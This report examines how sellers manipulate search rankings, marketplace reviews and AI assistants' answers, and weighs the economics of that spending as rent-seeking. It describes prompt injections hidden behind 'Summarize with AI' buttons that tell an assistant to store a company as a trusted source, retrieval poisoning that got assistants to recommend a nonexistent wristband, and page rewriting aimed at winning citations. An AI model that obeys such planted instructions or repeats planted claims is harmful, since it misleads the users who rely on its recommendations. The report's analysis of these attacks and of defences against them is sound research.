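# Manipulating search, recommendation and AI answers for commercial gain

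## How search, reviews and AI answers steer buyers, and where they can be tampered with

Many buyers find products through search engines, online marketplaces and AI assistants. Each responds to a query by selecting and ordering a few pages or products from a very large number. Sellers earn more when their products appear near the top, so they spend money to get them there. Some of that money goes into better products and clearer descriptions, and some into tampering with the material that the ranking or answer is based on. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web pages, or the links to them, so that a search engine ranks them higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), a newer practice, means writing or placing content so that an AI system cites, names or recommends its subject.

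Both crafts are profitable because buyers look at so few results. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on a fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service, reports that the ten results on Google's first page took about 95% of all clicks on unpaid results. The top result alone took about 35%, and the first result on page two took about 1%. Some of that gap must reflect quality, since better pages tend to rank higher. But position also matters, because moving the same page from first place to third cut its clicks by about half.

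AI search further narrows what buyers see. A system retrieves web pages, and a language model writes one answer from them, usually with citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. The data are observational and cover searches of all kinds, but the gap remained after controlling for the wording of the query and each person's habits. The median summary was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which draws on the same panel.

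AI services often answer shopping questions by favoring a single product. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 real product questions to several AI services, three times each (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). Of the ChatGPT responses that recommended anything, 79% stated a preference in the first person and 73% called some product the best. For Google's Gemini, the figures were 7% and 43%. Yet on average, only 18% of the products named across two ChatGPT runs of the same question appeared in both. This figure is a lower bound because the count treated two spellings of one product as two products. A seller therefore cannot hold first place in ChatGPT the way a page holds first place in Google, but it can hope to raise the share of answers that include its product.

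Product position influences AI shopping agents (programs that browse and buy for a user) as well as people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents choose among eight randomly arranged products on a mock marketplace. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. The models tested are now old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a similar preference for the first option.

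### One query in three systems

Suppose someone types "best blood-pressure monitor".

A classic search engine crawls the web and builds an index before anyone searches. When a query comes in, it finds the pages that match the words and ranks them using several signals. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these as keyword relevance, link structure, content quality and user engagement. A monitor maker controls the text of its own site. Links should come from other people's sites, but the maker can buy them, swap them, or build the other sites itself. Clicks come from searchers, but anyone can also pay people or use programs to imitate them. The buyer sees a list of links, with paid placements labeled, and can still compare them.

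On a marketplace such as Amazon, the same words bring up products, which Wen and colleagues describe as ranked largely by sales, reviews and sponsored placement. The seller writes the title and description and can openly buy a sponsored slot. Sales and ratings should come from strangers, but a seller can order its own goods through other accounts or pay for good reviews. Allouah and colleagues give some idea of how much such signals matter when the customers are AI agents. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 of a star raised that to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model, and an "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20% and 43%. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8% or 9%, with position held equal. Only the marketplace can award its badge, but anyone who can post a review can affect the star rating.

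An AI search service works in more stages. The language model turns the question into one or more searches. The system then fetches a pool of candidate pages or documents, a step called retrieval. A scoring rule selects the few that match best, and the model writes its answer from those. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observed part of this process through OpenAI's developer interface. On average, the search step returned 37 pages from 13 sites, and the answer cited about three pages. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the uncited pages also influenced the answer.

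Editorial and product-review sites made up 57% of the sites that ChatGPT displayed in this audit, but only 25% of those in Google's AI Overviews. Another 22% of the sites in the Overviews were community sites and others built on user-generated content (UGC), meaning posts, comments, reviews and articles that ordinary account holders can publish. Retailers made up 18% and manufacturers 16%. These shares are rough because a language model classified the sites and nobody systematically checked its work. Reddit alone appeared in 35% of the Overviews that showed sources. A monitor's maker can post on Reddit for free. It can also pay for a placement, an article that an outlet publishes to promote a client. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) (roughly, "the information game behind one AI recommendation"), an employee of a Chinese GEO firm described both routes: paid articles on news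 sites, because models give established media more weight, and cheap self-publishing accounts for volume.

Retrieved pages are only one of the inputs. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in December 2026, lists several others:

- prices, descriptions and similar data from merchants and other third parties, which merchants can apply to send directly
- whatever the assistant has stored in memory about the user
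- the response that the model generates before it considers any new search results, which reflects its training

The same page warns that OpenAI does not verify the reviews and ratings it summarises.

Companies have also tried to tamper with an AI assistant's memory, which seems to be the one input that belongs to the user. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had put links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Its researchers found 50 such texts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in 60 days of email traffic. These were attempts, and their success rate varied between assistants and over time. Some versions had stopped working by the time of the report.

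Wen and colleagues write the seller's problem down formally. For a query $q$, the model reads a context

$$C(q) \subseteq \text{Top-}k_R\big(q;\ \mathcal{D} \cup \{b, c\}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is everything else in the candidate pool, $R$ is the scoring rule and $k$ is the number of documents it keeps. The seller adds two kinds of text. The first, $b$, resembles the questions buyers ask and so gets retrieved. The second, $c$, changes how the model describes or ranks the product once it has been read. Most academic experiments assume that the text is already in the pool and study only $c$, whereas GEO firms have to work on both.

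The cut-off at $k$ makes the system sensitive to small changes. A page just below the cut-off contributes nothing to the answer, but a tiny gain in score brings it in. Wen and colleagues tested seven OpenAI and Google models on 30 pairs of questions that differed only in wording. With the Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of cited sites. A seller whose page makes the cut-off for one phrasing may therefore miss it for another, so GEO firms write for many phrasings at once.

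### Three channels, and three meanings of "poisoning"

Sellers and their agents manipulate these systems in three ways. Ranking manipulation alters the signals that determine the order of pages or products, such as links, page text and clicks. Content flooding is publishing reviews, pages, songs or books in bulk to capture attention or payments. Data poisoning plants material in the data an AI system learns from or reads. One campaign can do all three. For example, a few hundred fake reviews of a monitor can flood a marketplace, raise the product's rank and supply text that an AI assistant may quote.

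"Poisoning" itself needs taking apart, because news reports use the word for at least three different things.

| Kind | Where the material sits | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | In the data a model learns from | The model's later behaviour | Until the developer retrains or corrects the model |
| Retrieval poisoning | In pages or documents the system reads when it answers | Answers that draw on those pages; the model stays the same | Until the page disappears or retrieval stops returning it |
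| Prompt injection | In a page or link, as text the AI system treats as an instruction though its user did not write it | What the system does with the user's request | Often one conversation, but longer if the assistant stores the instruction in memory |

A Chinese case from March 2026 shows how different kinds of tampering get confused. Someone entered a nonexistent smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote promotional articles and published them online, and several AI assistants then recommended the wristband. News coverage described the AI as poisoned and even brainwashed. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, objected in Beijing Youth Daily to treating all such cases as the same. Lian said the first step is to distinguish problems that arise while a model is learning from those that arise while it is fetching material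 and acting on it, and compared the second kind to a reading room that somebody has stocked in advance. The wristband case is of the second kind, retrieval poisoning, because the articles were new and the assistants seem to have simply found them.

Microsoft calls the button trick "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a different kind of attack, a prompt injection whose effect the assistant saves. The user can undo it by deleting a memory entry, which would not help with the wristband. Over time, one kind of attack can turn into another. Lian warns of a loop in which planted articles enter later models' training data and then look like agreement among many independent sources.

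### Early web spam and the engines' replies

People were planting text for machines long before chatbots. The search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query, so site owners repeated popular terms dozens of times (keyword stuffing), often in text the same colour as the background. In response, search engines discounted repetition and eventually ignored the keyword field that site owners could fill in without visitors seeing it.

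In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a signal that did not depend on a page's own words. Constellation Research's *AEO, GEO, and What Happens as AEM Enters the Chat* (2026) dates SEO "in earnest" from that moment. PageRank treats a link as a vote and weighs the vote by the score of the page that casts it:

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\sum_i \frac{PR(T_i)}{C(T_i)}$$

Here the $T_i$ are the pages that link to page $A$, $C(T_i)$ is the number of links on each of them, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. Stuffing a page with keywords doesn't raise this score. But the first term gives every page 0.15 even if nothing links to it, and each page passes on 85% of its score through its links. A thousand empty pages that link only to one shop add 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 127.5 points, to the shop's score, while the average page has about 1. Networks of such pages became known as link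 farms.

To counter link farms, researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank in 2004. Under TrustRank, score flows outward only from sites that people have checked by hand, so a farm's empty pages start with no score. In 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft backed a tag that lets sites mark links they do not vouch for, which removed much of the value of links dropped in blog comments. Google changed its ranking to counter thin, mass-produced pages in 2011 and link schemes in 2012. Its spam policies forbid both.

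AI search is now going through a similar exchange. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek grades its sources, ranking government sites, official brand sites and central media highest and marking unlicensed self-publishing accounts as high risk. This is similar to TrustRank. Grading makes pages on unknown sites less valuable to sellers and placements in trusted outlets more valuable, and some outlets sell placements.

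### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

People don't agree on where to draw the line between the two. They mostly argue about whether the content is true, whether the seller has disclosed any payment, whether the content helps the reader, and whether it covertly addresses the machine.

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now advises on legal communications, told Beijing Youth Daily that only the first matters. He counts false information as poison, whether it praises a product or attacks a rival. Wen and colleagues divide GEO in a similar way. Honest and dishonest optimisers both seek visibility, but the honest ones accept that what they publish must be true and open to checking. Courts know how to apply a test of truth, and the wristband clearly fails it. But a paid review of a blood-pressure monitor would pass if it contained only facts and left out the unflattering ones.

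US consumer-protection rules require a clear label on paid advertising. On a search results page, the label appears beside the link, but an AI answer can omit it. Even if an outlet marks an article as sponsored, the model may repeat the article's claims as ordinary evidence. Both the page and the AI answer therefore have to be checked for clear disclosure.

Writing for machines is not suspect in itself, since OpenAI invites merchants to send it product data. Text fails the fourth test if it is hidden from the reader, like invisible keywords or an instruction behind a button, even when every word is true. This test is probably the easiest of the four to apply. Still, in his blog post *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) placed the buttons "along the same lines as search-engine optimization" and expected them to become big business.

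Marketers mostly see GEO as ordinary marketing. Seer Interactive's *What Is Generative Engine Optimization?*, from an agency that does such work, calls it an extension of SEO. Deloitte's *The GEO Methodology* presents it as a new discipline whose goal "is to be cited and recommended" rather than to rank highly. On this view, publishing test reports and consistent specifications where an AI system can find them serves the same purpose as a good brochure. The best argument for this view is that GEO helps newcomers. Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a Beijing industry alliance, told Beijing Youth Daily that many clients are lesser-known brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms and that AI systems seldom mention unprompted. But Wang also said that demand is keenest for products such as health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics, where margins are high and standards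 immature. Buyers have particular trouble checking claims about such products for themselves.

The hardest test to settle is whether the content helps the reader. A marketer quoted by the Medill Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University said that a top-five place on Google, plus an appearance in two or three "top" or "best" lists, "really cements your place at the top". Such articles, which rank or recommend several products in a category, are called listicles. A monitor maker's listicle that puts its own product first may be accurate, openly signed and useful to someone who knows nothing about monitors, but it may also crowd out an independent comparison. A study by Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan, described by CUHK Business School, finds that consumers think less of firms caught using synthetic content to influence AI answers, but that banning such content outright could backfire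 because the content can help buyers discover good products. Much then depends on whether the firms that spend most on visibility also have the better products. If they don't, the spending starts to look like what economists call rent-seeking, which means using up resources to capture existing income without creating matching value.

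## Economic theory: when does competing for visibility waste resources?

The economist Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974, but Gordon Tullock had made the argument behind it in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. At the time, economists' estimates of what monopolies and tariffs cost society were very small. The estimates counted the purchases that buyers give up when a price rises (the "Harberger triangle"), but treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from buyers to the firm, with no loss to society. Tullock argued that people spend real resources to win such transfers, or to stop others from winning them. Stealing a bicycle, for example, only moves wealth from one person to another, but the thief's time and the resources used to make the owner's lock are lost. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) summarizes the principle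 by saying that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger applied this reasoning to import licences, which are valuable when imports are restricted. Where governments gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. Where governments shared them among all applicants, too many importers went into business, each too small to be efficient. Where officials decided case by case, firms spent money on trips to the capital and sometimes on bribes. Sharing among applicants is the closest match to AI search, because sellers will publish extra pages about a product if each one raises the chance that an assistant names it.

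Krueger valued the rents in India at 7.3% of national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone in Turkey at about 15% of national product in 1968. These rents are the prizes, and they equal the waste only if competitors together spend the full value of each prize on winning it. Tullock, Krueger and Richard Posner all assumed this in their early work, as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison point out in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the share of a prize's value that competitors together use up, and it need not be 100%.

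### Which losses count

Suppose a maker of blood-pressure monitors spends $50,000 on GEO and takes $200,000 of profit from a rival whose monitor is just as good. The $200,000 is a transfer, which hurts the rival but leaves society as a whole no poorer. The part of the $50,000 that paid for writers' time and computing is a real loss, because those people and machines could have done something useful instead. Any part that became pure profit for an outlet that sold a placement is another transfer.

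In Krueger's account of bribery, a bribe that looks like a transfer from a businessman to an official can also waste resources. Bribes make official posts more attractive, so people invest in extra education or remain unemployed while they wait for a post. In the same way, a profitable trade in placements can draw people into running outlets that exist mainly to sell placements.

Manipulation causes four real losses, the first of which is the resources spent on it. The second is wrong purchases. If the rival's monitor was better, and 1,000 buyers each end up with a device worth $20 less to them at the same price, they have lost $20,000 of value. The third is lost trust. Buyers who learn that reviews are unreliable start to ignore the honest ones too, and sellers of good new products then have no cheap way to prove their quality. The fourth is spending on filters, moderators and lawyers to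 police manipulation, which corresponds to the bicycle lock. The rival's lost $200,000 is not one of these losses, though it is often the easiest figure to find. The size of the losses has to be measured, but theory can help predict when they should be large.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Tullock later supplied the model that economists still use for such races. Suppose $n$ sellers compete for a prize worth $V$, say the yearly profit from buyers who follow an AI assistant's recommendation. Seller $i$ publishes $x_i$ pages at a cost of $c$ each. Its share of the prize equals its share of all the pages, $X$, so its profit is

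$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - c\,x_i .$$

The seller keeps publishing until one more page brings in exactly what it costs:

$$V\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} = c .$$

If the sellers are all alike, then $X = nx$, and solving for $x$ gives each seller's output and everybody's total spending:

$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2 c}, \qquad n c x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n}.$$

Ten firms chasing $1 million therefore spend $90,000 each, or $900,000 in all. Each wins $100,000 and keeps $10,000 of it. If each had published a single page, they would have split the prize the same way and kept nearly all of it. Two firms would spend only half the prize between them.

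The unit cost $c$ does not appear in the formula for total spending. If AI halves the cost of a page, each firm publishes twice as many pages and spends what it spent before. The firms gain nothing from the cheaper technology, and everyone who has to deal with the pages is worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs a platform or its readers 10 cents to check each page:

| Cost of producing a page | Pages from all ten firms | Firms' total spending | Cost of checking them |
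|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90,000 | $900,000 | $9,000 |
| $5 | 180,000 | $900,000 | $18,000 |
| $1 | 900,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| $0.10 | 9,000,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

If each page costs $c$ to write and $k$ to check, the total cost is $(1 + k/c)$ times the firms' own spending. Checking adds little to the total when pages are expensive to write. Once a page costs less to write than to check, people outside the contest bear most of the cost. In practice, platforms would stop checking every page long before that point, and the cost would then take the form of wrong purchases or lost trust.

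Cheap text also changes which firms take part. Suppose nine of the ten firms cut their cost to $5 a page, while the tenth still pays a person $10. Together, the nine publish about 178,000 pages. The tenth firm's first page would earn about $5.60, less than it costs to write, so the firm drops out however good its product is. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*. When a platform pays creators in proportion to the quality of what they make, the rewards have the same form as in Tullock's contest. Whether a newcomer can enter then depends only on how cheaply it can make low-quality content.

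Entry by new firms can also lead to the full dissipation that early writers described. Suppose that setting up as a competitor costs $10,000. With ten firms in the contest, each earns exactly $10,000 after paying for its pages but before the setup cost, so an eleventh would lose money and stay out. Together, the ten spend $900,000 on pages and $100,000 on setting up, which uses up the full $1 million at stake. If setting up costs only $2,500, twenty firms enter, and their total spending is again $1 million.

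These results assume that doubling its pages doubles a firm's odds against its rivals. If extra pages matter less than that, firms spend less. For example, if the prize is divided in proportion to the square root of each firm's pages, the ten firms spend $450,000 in total. Retrieval systems that drop near-duplicates, or that read only a handful of pages, may well behave more like this. Applying the $900,000 figure to a real market therefore requires measuring how steeply visibility rises with the number of pages.

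Tullock's contest also assumes that the pages are worthless to readers. When the spending improves the product, it can be beneficial, and contest designers try to encourage it. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies a platform that ranks content by its true quality and chooses how much exposure each rank gets. The platform maximises the quality of what users see by giving all the exposure to the top item. It maximises the average quality of all submissions by spreading exposure evenly over all but the last item, provided that each further improvement costs more than the one before. Zhu and colleagues show that a platform can also raise quality by charging creators an entry fee and paying the money back out as rewards. These results all depend on the platform being able to see quality. If sellers can fake it, they are again competing through spending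 that doesn't help readers, as in Tullock's contest.

### The case that optimisation helps

There is a serious argument that even pure gaming can improve a ranking. Berman and Katona (2013) make it in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*. They deliberately leave out the kind of SEO that improves a page, and model only the kind that games the algorithm. Two sites compete for one unpaid ("organic") link, and there may also be one paid link. The search engine cannot see a site's quality $q_i$. It sees a score

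$$s_i = q_i + \alpha e_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the site's SEO effort, $\alpha$ is how well SEO works and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Effort costs the site $e_i^2/2$. In *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, a version from 2010, Berman and Katona describe the race as an all-pay auction with noise and head starts. Everyone pays, whether or not they win, and the better site starts ahead.

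With no paid link, SEO's effect on the ranking depends on whether good sites also earn more per visitor. If they do, they put more effort into SEO, which corrects some of the search engine's mistakes. If bad sites earn the most per visitor, as with spam, SEO makes the ranking worse.

Once the model includes the paid link, SEO makes the top result more likely to be a good site, even if bad sites earn more per visitor, as long as every site can afford the paid link. Buyers in the model click a link, immediately see how good the site is, and try the other link if they are disappointed. A bad site that wins the organic link therefore gains nothing, because its visitors leave through the good site's ad. A good site that wins the organic link saves the price of the ad, so only the good site has a reason to spend on SEO.

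This gain for buyers is real but small, as an invented example shows. Let the quality gap be 1, the error for each site lie anywhere between −1 and 1, SEO effectiveness be 1 and the ad price be 1. The better site then gets the organic link 87.5% of the time without SEO and 92% of the time with it. Buyers find the better site either way, so they only save one click in 4.5% of searches. The model only holds if a click costs them less than about 0.14, which makes the saving worth at most 0.006 per buyer. The better site spends 0.02 on SEO because this cuts its expected ad bill from 0.125 to 0.08. Ad payments are only a transfer to the search engine, so by Tullock's accounting cutting them is no gain to society, which is slightly worse off in this example even though the ranking has improved. When both sites are of high quality, both still spend on SEO and buyers gain nothing. When both are of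 low quality, neither spends anything on SEO, because a visitor to the organic link would move on to the other site's ad.

The assumption that buyers can see quality when they click is also a strong one. It is reasonable for a dress or a news article, but a blood-pressure monitor that reads ten points too low looks the same as an accurate one. The health products and cosmetics that Chinese GEO firms often promote are hard to judge even after months of use. AI answers weaken the assumption further because, as Pew's browsing panel showed, few people look past them, and a buyer who doesn't look further will stay with the recommended seller even if it is a bad one.

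### What gaming does to a signal

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) reaches a gloomier conclusion about how informative a score is once people try to raise it. In the paper's model, each agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were watching, and a gaming ability, which is how easily it can do more. For a website, the natural action is its real relevance to a query, and gaming ability is its skill at SEO or its willingness to use it. As the stakes rise, or as gaming gets easier, a high score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about relevance.

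Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, then work out what a platform should do about it. Their examples include SEO aimed at Google and fake reviews on Amazon. Let $\eta$ be a site's relevance, $\gamma$ its gaming ability and $\beta$ the weight that the platform puts on the score $x$. The site responds to that weight, so the platform sees

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma ,$$

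where $m$ is how easy the score is to manipulate. The more the platform relies on the score, the more noise it gets.

As a simple case, suppose relevance and gaming ability are independent and have equal variance, with $m = 1$. The platform's loss is the average squared error between its ranking and relevance.

- If it trusts the score completely (a weight of 1), its loss is 1, exactly as bad as ignoring the score.
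- If it keeps re-estimating the weight from the latest data until the estimate stops moving, it settles at 0.68, with a loss of 0.32.
- If it commits in advance to a weight of 0.59, its loss falls to 0.29.

When the platform sets the weight at 0.59, sites game less, so its own data will then point to a higher weight of about 0.74. The platform has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway. Frankel and Kartik prove in general that the best weight is below the settling point, and illustrate this with a best weight of 0.6 and a settling point of 0.7. The extra gain from going below the settling point is modest here, and most of the improvement comes from noticing the manipulation at all.

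A dominant platform can hold itself to such a rule more easily than one with competitors. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a bank that ignores part of what a credit score suggests loses out to banks that don't. Competing AI assistants could face the same pressure. *Muddled Information* also shows that giving more observers access to a signal can make it less informative for those who already used it, which seems relevant to AI assistants. If they start reading marketplace reviews, fake reviews become more profitable, and the reviews become less informative for people who were already reading them.

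Gaming is pure waste by assumption in these models, and Frankel and Kartik count only the accuracy of the ranking, not what sites spend. Even so, their disagreement with Berman and Katona mostly depends on whether the sellers with the best products also try hardest to gain visibility. If they do, a gamed score still roughly reflects product quality, but if quality and effort are unrelated, the score favors whoever is best at gaming. Neither pair offers data on this, and the answer probably differs a lot between markets such as hotels and diet pills.

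### A model of AI and rent-seeking, and where it fails

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, try to follow the whole market over time. They describe it by a single number, its transparency $S$, which runs from 0 (nobody can tell true from false) to 1 (everything is open to checking). Leaving out random shocks, transparency changes each period according to

$$S' = S + \gamma - \delta R ,$$

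where $\gamma$ is the improvement that AI brings by making information easier to find and check, $R$ is the average rent-seeking effort and $\delta$ is the damage that each unit of effort does. (These Greek letters have nothing to do with the ones above.) An agent's payoff from its own effort is

$$\beta R(1-S) + \Delta B_{AI} - cR^2 - \tau R .$$

The factor $1-S$ is there because rent-seeking is more profitable in a murky market. $\Delta B_{AI}$ is any extra gain from AI-enabled manipulation, $cR^2$ is the cost of effort, and $\tau$ is a tax on that effort. Society's loss is $\phi R^2 + \psi(1-S)^2$, where the first term is the loss from wasted effort and the second is the loss from murkiness.

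Zhang and Zhang then look for a steady state, where $S$ stops changing. That requires $\gamma = \delta R$, so $R^* = \gamma/\delta$. They claim that the steady state is stable and that a tax reduces rent-seeking there.

The formula looks suspect because it doesn't include the agents' profits, their costs or the tax, so a tax cannot change $R^*$. It also implies that rent-seeking increases as AI gets better at making markets transparent. Zhang and Zhang's proof about the tax holds $S$ fixed, although $S$ changes in their model.

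Stability fails too, at least for the payoff that they suggest themselves. Leave out the unspecified AI term. The agent's best choice is then

$$R = \frac{\beta(1-S) - \tau}{2c},$$

or zero if that is negative. Substituting this into the equation for $S'$ shows that any gap between $S$ and its steady-state value gets multiplied each period by

$$1 + \frac{\delta\beta}{2c},$$

which is always greater than 1. Small deviations grow. A slightly murkier market makes rent-seeking more profitable, which makes the market murkier still. Zhang and Zhang's own linear approximation leads to the same multiplier once their payoff goes into it, although they conclude that deviations die out.

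With $\beta = 1$, $c = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and no tax, $R = 1 - S$ and the steady state is at $S = 0.8$, where $R = \gamma/\delta = 0.2$. This steady state is a tipping point, because any gap between $S$ and 0.8 grows by half each period. A market that starts at 0.85 rises to 0.875, 0.91 and 0.97, then reaches full transparency. One that starts at 0.75 falls to 0.725, 0.69 and 0.63, and reaches zero in the seventh period.

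A tax of 0.2 lowers the tipping point to 0.6. It leaves $R$ at the steady state unchanged, but the market that started at 0.75 now climbs to 1 instead of collapsing. Once a market has fallen to zero, recovery would take a tax above 0.8. If real markets work anything like this, preventing a collapse takes a much smaller tax than reversing one. This conclusion is more interesting than the one Zhang and Zhang draw, but it rests on equations that nobody has fitted to data.

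The neglected AI term could restore stability, but only if it made manipulation more profitable as the market becomes more transparent, by enough to outweigh the $1-S$ effect but not by so much that the market overshoots. This is plausible because people who trust an AI assistant's answers act on them, so a seller may gain more from corrupting a trusted assistant than a distrusted one. The model's behaviour depends on whether trust or a lack of transparency attracts more manipulation, which is an empirical question.

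Zhang and Zhang also run a simulation with up to 100 agents over 100 rounds. Rent-seeking falls from about 1 to almost 0 between rounds 15 and 20, and transparency rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1. They read this as confirming their theory. But the simulation ends at the edge of the possible range, where a market with a tipping point should end up, and not at $\gamma/\delta$. It also adds fines, detection and reputations that are missing from the basic model, and these seem to cause much of the change. A robustness check that varies the weights $\phi$ and $\psi$ finds hardly any difference, which is unsurprising because the weights enter society's loss and not the agents' payoffs. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they had no large datasets to calibrate the model, so it can't show whether any actual market is near a tipping point.

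### Sellers and platforms adapting to each other

A more recent model gives the platform a better option than a tax. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, set up a repeated game between an AI search platform and a supplier that rewrites web pages to win citations. In each round the supplier sees the platform's current defence and rewrites its pages accordingly. The platform sees only the pages before and after, so it has to guess the supplier's strategy before updating its defence. They ran the game for five rounds on shopping queries, with a standard warning in the AI system's instructions as the defence. Early edits were mild, but unsupported claims and made-up details accumulated, and the quality of both pages and answers fell below its level without manipulation.

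Their analysis explains why the platform gives ground. Let $q$ be a page's quality and $m$ the amount of manipulation in it. Near the point where defence starts, the best penalty on signs of manipulation is

$$a^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{B - \mu\,\beta_q\,\mathrm{cov}(q,m)}{Q + g}\right\}.$$

$B$ is how much the penalty reduces the supplier's visibility, $\mu$ is the weight the platform puts on not demoting good pages by mistake, and $\beta_q$ is the weight that quality has in citations. The denominator collects the terms that make a heavy penalty less attractive. If the good pages are also heavily optimised, the covariance is large, the penalty hits good pages, and the platform's best choice is to weaken it or drop it. This complicates Berman and Katona's result that optimisation does least harm when the best sellers do most of it, because platforms also find it hardest to punish the other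 sellers in that case.

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding substance as well as penalising manipulation. A rewrite earns credit for each checkable fact it makes more prominent, provided the original page supports that fact. For a pair of earbuds, an eight-hour battery life would count but "industry-leading" would not. The platform subtracts the credit from the page's suspicion score, then ranks pages with lower scores first.

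They test the reward scheme against three other defences, using three sets of queries and three fairly small models. The main score adds two percentages: how much the defence cut the rewritten pages' visibility, and how far that visibility ended up above or below its level before any rewriting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on shopping queries, removing suspicious pages cut their visibility by 50% and left them 51% below where they had started, for a total of about −1. The reward scheme cut visibility by 14% and left the pages 2% above their starting level, for a total of almost 17. It had the highest total in all nine combinations of queries and models.

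That total is a poor measure, however. Write $g_0$ for visibility before rewriting, $g_a$ for visibility after rewriting with no defence, and $g_d$ for visibility with the defence. The sum of the two percentages simplifies to $g_d(1/g_0 - 1/g_a)$. Whenever rewriting raises visibility, this total increases as the manipulated pages keep more of their visibility, so a platform that did nothing could score well. The direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show smaller gains. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the rewritten pages 0.760 on average under the reward scheme and 0.741 under the next-best defence. For the answers that users would read, the ratings were 0.520 and 0.515.

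The scheme held up reasonably well when the supplier knew its rules. The total fell but stayed well above the total under the warning, since the easiest way to earn credit is to bring out real facts. The scheme was much weaker when the platform checked claims against outside pages, because the attacker could write those too, so Xu and colleagues check only against the page's earlier version. But a page that was false from the start then earns credit for stating its falsehoods more clearly, and a new page has no earlier version to check against. The game also has only one supplier pool and one platform, whereas simulations such as CHASE let many sellers optimise at once.

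### Platforms as rent-seekers

The platform not only decides which sellers are visible but also sells visibility. If ten firms spend $900,000 writing useless pages, their work is wasted. If that $900,000 instead goes to the platform for a sponsored slot, the platform has the money and society has lost nothing yet. By Tullock's accounting, advertising should therefore be the less wasteful way to compete.

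Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has worked on this with the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, thinks platforms have abused their position. In *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), he argues that Google and Amazon first profited by directing people's attention well. When growth slowed, they began to charge sellers for attention that good products used to get for free. On Amazon, typically only four of the first twenty products in a search were unpaid results. O'Reilly and colleagues at University College London found that the most-clicked sponsored products were 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measure of price, quality and popularity. People kept clicking at the top of the page out of habit, although the best products were now further down.

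If so, the ad fees are a transfer, but they come with real losses because buyers end up with worse products and sellers pass on part of the fees in higher prices. But the 33% figure uses Amazon's unpaid ranking as the standard of quality, and that ranking relies partly on reviews and popularity, which sellers also manipulate.

Other evidence shows that a platform can easily shift clicks from unpaid to paid results. In *Design of Search Engine Services*, Edelman and Lai (2016) compared similar searches with and without Google's own flight-search box. Where the box appeared prominently, clicks on ads rose by more than half and clicks on unpaid results fell by about the same number. This gave airlines and travel sites that ranked high in the unpaid results a new reason to buy ads.

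But more advertising isn't always worse for users. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) reports an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for a random group among 3.3 million US users. Judging by their behavior, users preferred more prominent ads. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, which suggests that ads helped people find sites that the unpaid ranking had not caught up with. The random assignment and large sample make this strong evidence, but only about one step up or down from one search engine's usual level of advertising. It is not evidence about a page with sixteen ads and four unpaid results. O'Reilly himself thinks the harm is smaller at Google than at Amazon, since many Google searches show no ads at all.

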